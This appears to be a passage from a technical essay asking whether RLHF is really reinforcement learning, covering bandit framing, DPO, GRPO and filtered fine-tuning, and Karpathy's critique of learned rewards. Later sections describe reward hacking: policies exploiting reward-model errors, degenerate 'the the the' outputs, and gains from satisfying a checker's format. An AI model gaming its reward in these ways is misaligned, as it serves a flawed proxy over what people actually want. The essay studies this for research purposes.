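When a language model adds a token, there is only one possible resulting text, unlike in Go, where a player has to prepare for several possible replies to a move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the main appeal of the bandit view, because training doesn't have to explore how the environment responds.

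RLHF also involves less planning than full RL. In full RL, an action can be worth taking because it leads to a state with better later rewards, and the policy affects which states it learns from. In RLHF, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the answer to one doesn't affect which comes next. Some planning is still needed within each answer, since a model that ends the first line of a limerick with "orange" makes the rest much harder to write. The only uncertainty within an answer comes from the model's own sampling of later tokens.

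The bandit view also leaves out feedback on the steps within an answer. When OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human comparisons in 2017, the reward model scored individual moments of behavior, so it could learn to favor movements that recurred in the preferred clips. A single score for a finished answer can't directly provide this detail. The 2023 survey describes recovering some of it by dividing the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights (roughly, how much each token influenced the score). *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) goes further and argues for modeling RLHF as a token MDP with a reward for each token. The total reward would still depend only on the prompt and the answer, so the problem could still be called a bandit problem, but an algorithm that used only the total would discard useful information.

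The remaining problem is still very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and *REBEL* (2024) notes that the number grows exponentially with length. A typical textbook bandit has about ten arms. Training can't cover every answer, so it has to sample a few and generalize from them. The reward still arrives only after the last token.

### Two arguments that RLHF isn't RL

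In *RLHF without RL*, a post for ICLR Blogposts, Michael Panchenko starts from the bandit reduction but finds the flow of information "even more troubling". An RL agent normally learns from how something outside it responds. In RLHF, Panchenko writes, "the environment consists of the policy itself". The model writes the answers, the reward model is fixed, and no new human judgment arrives while the policy is training. On this view, RLHF resembles supervised learning, or RL on a fixed dataset, more than online RL. Panchenko adds that popular RLHF software barely mentioned environments, and cites DPO as further support because it pursues the same objective without sampling any answers.

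This is correct about the human preferences, but taken strictly the argument would also rule out AlphaZero, which played only against itself and received no new information during training. The rules of chess are short and determine the result of every game, so in principle they already contained everything AlphaZero learned, yet it needed millions of games to learn it. Sampling can therefore be useful even when it adds no new data, because it shows which of a model's own outputs do well under a rule that is too complicated to solve directly. A more important difference between AlphaZero and RLHF is that the rules of chess define winning, while a reward model only estimates what people want. Karpathy's objection to RLHF is based on this difference.

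Finbarr Timbers, who spent five years working on games at DeepMind, also excludes RLHF, but for another reason. In an interview with Lambert in late 2024, he said the classic definition of RL, the MDP, was too broad because it could also describe supervised learning. He found it more useful to ask whether a task requires non-trivial exploration or discovering new knowledge. Atari games do, because the program starts out not knowing how to play. He called RLHF "RL inspired fine-tuning" and said people could do it without reading the standard RL textbook. But he thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did explore, because it was discovering things that weren't in its dataset. Lambert was less sure, and wanted to see more open replications before calling it a breakthrough in exploration.

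RLHF explores to some degree, because the model's answers vary and training makes an unusual answer more common if it scores well. But the KL penalty reduces exploration, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and standard RLHF doesn't seek out an answer just because it is untested. These limits don't follow from RLHF's bandit structure. Exploration is central to bandit problems, because a gambler who always pulls the best-looking arm may never find a better one.

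### The reply from the textbooks

The simplest reply is that RL already includes problems like this. Textbooks teach bandits before MDPs, and an MDP with deterministic transitions is still an MDP. Lambert's examples of classic RL include CartPole, a standard test for RL algorithms in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. CartPole's physics are usually deterministic. Any problem with deterministic transitions can be treated as a bandit by counting a whole sequence of actions as one arm. A robot learning to get out of a fixed maze could be described as choosing an arm in this sense, but few people would say that it wasn't doing RL.

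Timbers's worry about supervised learning also has a good answer. In supervised learning, the data show the right action, whereas in a bandit problem the learner finds out only how good its own choice was. RLHF scores answers that the model itself generated, so by this test it belongs with RL.

But textbooks usually treat the contextual bandit as a halfway case, and speak of the full RL problem only when actions also affect the next situation. So people who say that RLHF isn't full RL are using the term correctly. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) takes this middle position, describing preference training as a "degenerate" MDP with a single step. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) classifies RLHF as inverse RL, in which a program infers a reward from human data and then learns to maximize it. That describes where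 the reward comes from, but the policy still faces a one-step problem.

### Testing the bandit view

If RLHF is a bandit problem, methods designed for harder problems shouldn't help much. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues tested this at the AI company Cohere in *Back to Basics* (2024). PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partial answer. This makes the updates less noisy, but the critic's mistakes bias them. PPO also limits large updates, using a procedure called clipping. Both precautions make sense for a robot that starts from random behavior, because a few unlucky attempts can ruin its policy.

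A fine-tuned language model starts from a much better position because its earlier training and the prompt have already put most of the probability on a few of the tokens in its vocabulary. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected fairly steady updates without PPO's critic and clipping. They found that PPO earned the highest reward when they set it to rely on the critic as little as possible. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off did no harm.

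They then compared PPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method from 1992, which they applied to whole answers. They also tried RLOO, a variant that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. They tested models of about seven billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and holding helpful, harmless conversations. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output beat the original answer in the dataset.

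| Method | What counts as an action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The most relevant comparison is between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient, which is much the same method applied token by token. REINFORCE did better by 0.3 to 3 points, so treating each token as an action gained nothing. However, the two methods also used different baselines, which may explain part of the difference.

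PPO's poor results are harder to interpret. In the Llama dialogue test, its answers averaged under 17 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE. The training run seems to have settled on very short replies, and a better-tuned PPO might have done considerably better.

These results support the bandit view, at least for fairly small models and a single score at the end. They don't justify giving up RL, since REINFORCE is itself an RL algorithm and RLOO with four samples beat DPO in all three tests. In an interview with Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, Ahmadian also said he expected the bandit approach to lag behind methods that account for intermediate steps in code or mathematics, where it may be possible to reward each line or equation.

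### When an answer affects what comes next

The bandit description fails once a model's output changes the situation it faces later. Suppose a customer with two open orders asks an assistant to cancel "my order". If the model picks one at random, it is right half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. If it asks which order the customer means, it earns nothing for that reply, but it can then cancel the right one and earn 1. The model therefore learns to guess if training scores each reply separately, and to ask if training adds up the rewards over the conversation. The customer's response is also uncertain, whereas the result of adding a token to the text is known in advance.

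Standard RLHF avoids this by treating the earlier turns of a conversation as part of a fixed prompt. Labelers might still prefer the clarifying question, because they can guess how the conversation would continue. The reward model's score then includes that guess, but training never checks whether it was right.

Tools have a similar effect. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model reads a web page and a shopping instruction, then types a search or clicks a button. The shop returns the next page, a reward and a signal indicating whether the task is over. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) models this interaction as a partially observable MDP, in which the model sees only part of the state. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for the kind of agent training that spread in 2025 and 2026, counts each round of interaction as "a proper RL transition".

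However, a paper's formal model can cover more than its experiments test. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) defines an MDP in which writing text has deterministic results and calling a tool has uncertain ones, but all fifteen of its experimental setups use a single turn with no tools, which makes them ordinary bandit problems.

RLHF also changes when developers repeat the labeling. They can train a model, ask people to compare its answers, update the reward model and train again. The 2017 work on robots and Atari games did this continuously, but when the labels stopped early, the Pong agent never learned to score. InstructGPT did less of this. Most of its comparisons were between answers from supervised models, and only some involved models already trained with PPO.

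Each answer is still a single action here, so every round is still a bandit problem. But Panchenko's point about information no longer holds, because people are judging answers that the earlier model would rarely have written. Exploration also matters more, because if the model never produces an unusual kind of answer, nobody labels one, and the next reward model has to score that kind of answer without having trained on any examples of it.

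Over several rounds, a model's answers help determine the rewards it receives later. This is the feedback loop of RL, with the labelers as part of the environment. But the usual algorithms don't plan across rounds. They maximize the current score within each round and give the model no credit for an answer that would be informative to label.

Ordinary RLHF, with one round of labels and one reply per prompt, meets the formal definition of RL in about its simplest form. How far it resembles AlphaZero depends on the criterion:

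| Criterion | RLHF, one round of labels | AlphaZero | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its own attempts | Yes | Yes | No, from example answers |
| Feedback | A score for the whole answer | The result of the game | The example's next token, at every step |
| Actions affect later states | Only within the answer | Yes | No |
| Uncertain transitions | None | The opponent's replies | None |
| Exploration | Limited by the starting model and the KL penalty | Extensive, starting from random play | None |
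| New human data during training | None | None | None |
| Reward is the true goal | No, an estimate of it | Yes | No reward |
| Formal type of problem | Contextual bandit, or an MDP with certain transitions | MDP, seen from one player's side | Supervised learning |

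## When RLHF training reduces to supervised learning

When a whole answer counts as one action, a one-line formula gives the best possible policy for RLHF. Several researchers have started from that formula, or from similar algebra, and concluded that RLHF and the methods that followed it are a kind of supervised learning. The algebra is correct under its assumptions, but some of the "supervised" methods it leads to are very unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't obvious what the conclusion means.

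### The best policy under a KL penalty

RLHF maximizes the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this problem exactly, using a result that was already familiar in RL. For a single prompt $x$, changing the sign and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

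The next step is to define a new distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize can be written as the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

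Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

With $\beta = 1$, the three products are 0.5, 1.09 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. B is more probable than C despite its lower reward, because the reference model rarely produced C. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, and C becomes the most probable.

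An answer with reference probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the practical limit is stricter than the formula suggests. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward advantage of about 9 points would in theory make an answer with a probability of $10^{-40}$ as likely as a very common one. But RLHF learns from answers that the model writes, and the model would never write that answer, so training could not raise its probability by rewarding it.

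Developers also can't use the formula to compute the best policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and there are far too many to add up. They used PPO because it can approach $\pi^*$ from samples.

### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand the method. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi^*$ is exactly the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. PPO then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a distribution by adjusting a simpler one to match it as closely as possible.

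On this view, the penalty guards against bad reward scores and also keeps the model's answers varied. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or splits it among tied answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A Go program loses nothing by always playing the best move, but a language model that writes the same story every time is much less useful, even if it is the best story.

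Sampling from $\pi^*$ doesn't require training a model either. In the example above, software could draw an answer from the reference model, keep it with probability $\exp((r-2)/\beta)$, and otherwise draw again. At $\beta = 1$ it would keep A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always, and the kept answers would be distributed exactly as in the table. This takes about three draws per answer, or nine at $\beta = 0.25$. Real rewards would require far more draws, but the target distribution itself does not depend on RL.

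Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that RL without the KL penalty degrades the model, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence and isn't equivalent to RL, gets comparable results. They conclude that the good results come from minimizing a divergence and that calling the KL-penalized method RL is "just a redescription".

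The penalty clearly matters, but this doesn't settle what to call the method. Panchenko mentions in his post for ICLR Blogposts that RL researchers know the formula for $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann policy. Korbak and colleagues themselves derive their reading from "control as inference", a framework that recasts RL problems generally as Bayesian ones. So a lot of RL that nobody would want to rename can also be described in Bayesian terms.

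The Bayesian reading also describes where training would end up if it ran to convergence, but real training may stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account also doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as researchers at Anthropic had found.

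*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to the whole trajectory of an agent. This needs care if the environment involves chance, because reweighting trajectories by their rewards makes both good decisions and good luck more probable, but a policy can change only its decisions. For the same reason, Decision Transformer may take a gamble that loses on average if all the winning episodes include it. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

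### DPO: training on preferences without sampling

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the best policy to get rid of the reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ remains, but the Bradley-Terry formula for labelers' choices uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the best policy makes C about 3.18 times as probable as the reference model did, and B about 1.17 times. The logarithms of those two numbers differ by 1, which is also the difference between the two answers' rewards. The policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, are therefore enough to predict the labelers' choices.

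Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to recorded choices:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\!\big[\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the score the policy implies for an answer, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. Developers use the same loss to train a reward model, but here the scores are the policy's own log-ratios. The dataset is fixed, the model generates no text during training, and developers can use standard classification software.

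Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The size of the update depends on how badly the model ranks the pair, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without scaling the updates this way. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model produced little except the word "when", repeated.

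The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so that one score per answer explains every choice. It also assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability and that the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, which an actual network may not be. Matching the optimum of RLHF also requires enough comparisons to determine how all the answers rank, but a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of the answers.

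The last assumption matters most in practice. A reward model trained on the same comparisons also has to extrapolate to new answers, but RLHF then samples answers from the policy, scores them and updates the policy based on the scores. DPO never samples or scores the policy's new answers. Later experiments found that the two methods can produce different models from the same data, even though they share an optimum under ideal conditions.

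Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", but Cai interprets its gradient as RL. If the preferred answer has a reward of +1 and the rejected one −1, the DPO update is the REINFORCE update multiplied by a weight that is larger for badly ranked pairs. The algebra is right, but REINFORCE assumes that the answers come from the current policy, and in DPO they come from a fixed dataset. So DPO isn't RL if RL requires a system to learn from its own attempts.

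*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers some support for this distinction. It found that DPO moves models steadily towards implicit targets, much as supervised learning does, while the PPO updates that lower probabilities showed no stable target.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The stronger claim concerns methods that do sample from the current model. The main example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO drops PPO's critic. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

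$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it, by a third as much, for every token in the six wrong ones.

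If six of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each mistake gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore learns only from questions that the model gets right some of the time, and the set of such questions changes as the model improves.

GRPO needs more samples than PPO, Lambert explains, because it compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question. DeepSeekMath's developers sampled 64 answers to each question when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. They scored the answers with a reward model, whereas in most later work a program checks the final answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The argument about supervised learning is clearest for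 RLVR.

### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue that two assumptions are the main problem with the claims made for RL. The first is that a state is only the tokens written so far, which turns the task into a bandit problem. The second is that every token in an answer gets an equal share of the credit. They show that under both assumptions, GRPO becomes a form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers.

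The full GRPO objective includes a KL penalty and PPO's clipping. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect, and assume that the policy hasn't moved far enough for clipping to apply. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so it comes out of the sum over tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, all the correct answers to a question share one advantage, $A^+$, and all the wrong ones share another, $A^-$. For freshly sampled answers, the gradient is then

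$$\frac{1}{G}\left[A^{+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;+\; A^{-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The first sum is what supervised fine-tuning would compute if someone supplied the correct answers as examples. The second is the same thing with a negative sign. The procedure amounts to sampling some answers, checking them, training towards the correct ones and away from the wrong ones, and repeating, which Samineni and colleagues call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

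They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Their version gave correct and wrong answers the same fixed weight instead of GRPO's advantages. The table shows the percentage of test problems that two small Qwen 2.5 models solved.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
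|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 22.7 | under 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Filtered, correct and wrong answers | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

The methods score similarly on GSM8K, even with larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with filtered fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers. But GSM8K may be too easy to show differences between them. Training a model only to avoid its wrong answers worked about as well as anything else, which would be strange if the model were learning mathematics. DeepSeek's instruction-tuned mathematics model, another starting point, scored 0.07% before this training and over 80% after it. A model built for mathematics surely knew how to solve grade-school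 problems already, so much of that gain probably came from learning to give answers in a form the checker accepted.

Countdown is more informative, but its results are less consistent. On the larger Qwen model, GRPO beat the full filtered method by 5.5 points, more than one would expect by chance with about 1,000 test problems, and beat the version without wrong answers by 18 points. On the smaller model, the version without wrong answers scored highest. Samineni and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable, which is reasonable for GSM8K but a bit generous for Countdown.

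They also use the formula to explain why answers tend to grow longer during GRPO training, which DeepSeek had presented as a sign that the model was learning to think. Dividing by the answer's length, $|y_i|$, spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. On Countdown, the wrong answers did grow much longer, while the correct ones hardly changed. The division can't be the whole explanation, because answers still grew longer in later experiments with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by each answer's length.

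The second assumption is also optional. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that scores each step of a solution and credits each token only for the steps after it. Tokens in the same answer then have different advantages, so the reduction no longer holds.

### Different curves with the same top

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, compare the methods by what each one maximizes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Plain REINFORCE with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes $p$, averaged over the questions. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes on only the correct answers, maximizes approximately $\log p$. GRPO maximizes approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

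All three increase with $p$ and are highest when $p = 1$, so a model that could answer every question perfectly would satisfy all of them. They differ in how hard they push on each question along the way. The slope of each curve gives the strength of the push:

| Current success rate | REINFORCE, $1$ | GRPO, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Rejection sampling, $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
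| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

Rejection sampling concentrates on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. GRPO pushes hard both on those questions and on ones the model nearly always gets right. These figures assume very large groups of samples. With groups of eight, the push on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time falls to about 7.7 for rejection sampling and 2.6 for GRPO, because most groups contain no correct answer to learn from.

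Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to plain $p$. They compare this to an old choice in statistics between two loss functions for classifiers, where the better option depends on the task. This makes GRPO look less special, but GRPO is still not ordinary supervised learning. The rejection sampling they analyze draws new answers from the current model at every step, and they describe most RL for language models as looking like supervised learning "with the catch" that the model generates its own outputs.

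### What ordinary fine-tuning lacks

That catch is a large one. *DeepSeekMath* writes all these methods as one formula, in which each answer's gradient gets a coefficient. The methods then differ in where the answers come from and what the coefficient is:

| Method | Source of the answers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed set of examples | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, offline | The starting model, sampled once | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
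| Rejection sampling, online | The model in training | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| DPO | Usually the starting model, in pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the other |
| GRPO | The model in training, in groups | Positive above the group's average, negative below it |

It is hard to say where in the table supervised learning stops. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of RL in which the data never change and every reward is +1. Qin and Springenberg made a similar claim in the title of a 2025 paper cited by *PriFT* (2026), "Supervised fine tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning (and can be improved)". If GRPO can be described as SFT with added components, SFT can equally be described as RL with components removed, and the algebra doesn't determine which description is right.

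It is more helpful to ask, as with RLHF, whether the model learns from answers it is given or from scores on its own answers. By that test, filtered iterative fine-tuning falls on the RL side. Nobody gives the model a solution to copy, its answers change as it learns, and it may start to solve questions it always failed earlier in training. When it trains only on correct answers, the method is close to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. Samineni and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the value of RL here lies in "on-policy exploration and outcome-based filtering". They show that the training lacks credit assignment within an answer.

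The other addition is training on wrong answers. Supervised learning has a natural end point, where the model matches its examples, but lowering the probability of a wrong answer has none, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. The freed probability may also go to something worse. This can make training fail, as it did on Countdown, where training on wrong answers alone produced scores of zero. Dropping wrong answers avoids this, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that it also keeps the model close to the one that wrote the data, so progress soon requires new samples.

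Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from wrong answers with a proper supervised loss. If a model answers a question correctly a fraction $q$ of the time, its distribution is a mixture of its correct answers and its wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = q\,\pi^{+} + (1-q)\,\pi^{-}$$

Any guess about $\pi^+$ therefore implies a guess about $\pi^-$. The new policy serves as the guess about $\pi^+$. Suppose $q$ is 0.25 and the model writes a certain wrong answer with probability 0.3. If the new policy also gives that answer probability 0.3, so does the implied $\pi^-$. If the new policy gives it zero, the implied $\pi^-$ gives it 0.4, the highest value possible. Fitting the implied $\pi^-$ to the wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood therefore teaches the new policy to avoid them, and the process ends at the latest when the new policy gives them zero probability.

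This method has the same gradient as GRPO when the model takes only one update from each batch of samples and each question is weighted suitably. It matched or beat GRPO on mathematics with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised methods had lagged mainly because they ignored wrong answers, not because of "any inherent superiority of RL". That is fair as a comment on the mathematics that inspired each method. But their method is supervised only in its loss function, since the model still attempts each question, learns which attempts failed and tries again after every round.

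More recently, *Aletheia* (2026) tried to measure how much each addition contributes by removing them from GRPO one at a time while training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct answers did worse than fine-tuning on fresh ones, by 13.6% for small models and 8.6% for larger ones. A method that used wrong answers but only partly fresh samples did better at every size than fine-tuning on fresh correct answers alone. But *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that wrong answers can also hold back the probability of correct ones, perhaps because the two share many of the same steps.

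The most direct test of the supervised reading is *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026). Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about filtering and transforming ranges of integers, and compared GRPO with rejection sampling on the same prompts. The base model wrote 192 answers to each prompt once, at the start, and rejection sampling used only the correct ones. For each set of prompts, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for rejection sampling and one for GRPO, so careless tuning of rejection sampling can't explain a win for GRPO.

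GRPO outperformed rejection sampling by 8 to 11 points on all three sets of prompts. With prompts of mixed difficulty, GRPO raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8%, while rejection sampling reached 69.6%. Rejection sampling did no better when it used only prompts that the base model sometimes solved, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. So GRPO's advantage here didn't come from ignoring prompts that are too easy or too hard.

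Chaudhry explains that this doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, because their filtered method sampled new answers at every step. Chaudhry also ran rejection sampling in three rounds, drawing new answers from the improved model in the second and third. This recovered about 3 of the 11 points on one set of prompts. Even that is uncertain, since running the same model on a different machine could change its score by 2 points. GRPO had refreshed its samples 300 times and also learned from wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate those two effects. Rejection sampling was also at a disadvantage because only 595 of its 7,961 training answers for the mixed set came from hard prompts, and GRPO gained most on hard problems. A version that balanced the prompts and resampled at every step might close much of the gap, but it would then differ from GRPO mainly in not learning from wrong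 answers.

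## Karpathy's argument that a learned reward makes RLHF weak

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy published a post called *RLHF is just barely RL*, arguing that a score learned from human opinions is so easy to fool that RL can't get far with it. His complaint is about the reward itself, whereas the reductions to supervised learning take the reward as given and concern what the algorithm does with it. Experiments support much of his argument. But they also show the same weakness in methods that involve no RL, so the weakness is an odd reason to deny that RLHF is RL.

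### An AlphaGo trained on opinions

AlphaGo played games and learned from whether it won. Karpathy imagines training it with RLHF instead. As The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* describes it, people pick the board position they prefer from each pair they are shown. A reward model learns to imitate people's "vibe check" from about 100,000 of these choices, and RL then trains the program to reach positions that the reward model scores highly.

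Karpathy gives two reasons why this program would never play very well. The first is that people's impressions of a position can be wrong, so the program would be trained on a poor proxy for winning. The second, which he considers much worse, is that training would soon find strange positions that are unlike any the reward model had learned from but happen to get very high scores.

Karpathy thinks chatbots have both problems. Their reward models measure "what looks good to humans" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog), and a model trained for too long may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He concludes that RLHF is useful but isn't RL in the way AlphaGo's training was.

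Karpathy's thought experiment is a little unfair to RLHF, because the labelers in it judge unfinished games of Go, while RLHF labelers judge finished answers. Anyone who knows the rules can work out who won a finished game, so those labels would be almost perfect, though no rule settles which of two finished poems is better. Labeling finished games would deal with Karpathy's first reason but not his second, because a reward model trained on those labels might still misjudge odd positions.

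AlphaGo is also a poor example of RL that can run for a long time, because its move-choosing network was trained with RL for only a day. AlphaZero is a better example.

### Learned rewards in video games

Atari games offer a fairly close test because researchers can hide the real score during training and then use it to measure how well the program plays. In some of their 2017 Atari and robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues had software answer the comparisons, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Simulated robots trained with 1,400 of these comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behavior that usually led to reward later.

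Human labels beat ordinary RL in the driving game Enduro for the same reason. A program that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the labelers gave it credit for getting closer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, however, programs trained on learned rewards never did as well as those trained on the real score.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of human play to the comparisons. Without seeing the game's score, the program beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and humans in two. In some cases, it exploited mistakes in the learned reward.

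So a reward learned from opinions can sometimes take a program past human level, which is surprising given Karpathy's first reason. But Go is probably close to the worst case for learning from opinions, because it's much harder to judge the middle of a Go game than to see whether one car is overtaking another.

### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers call the problem in Karpathy's second reason over-optimization. Past some point, raising the score that the reward model gives makes the answers worse. Measuring this with people takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge answers from many stages of training.

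In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

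They optimized either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. Best-of-$n$ leaves the language model unchanged, but the answers it keeps have a different distribution from the model's ordinary answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples.

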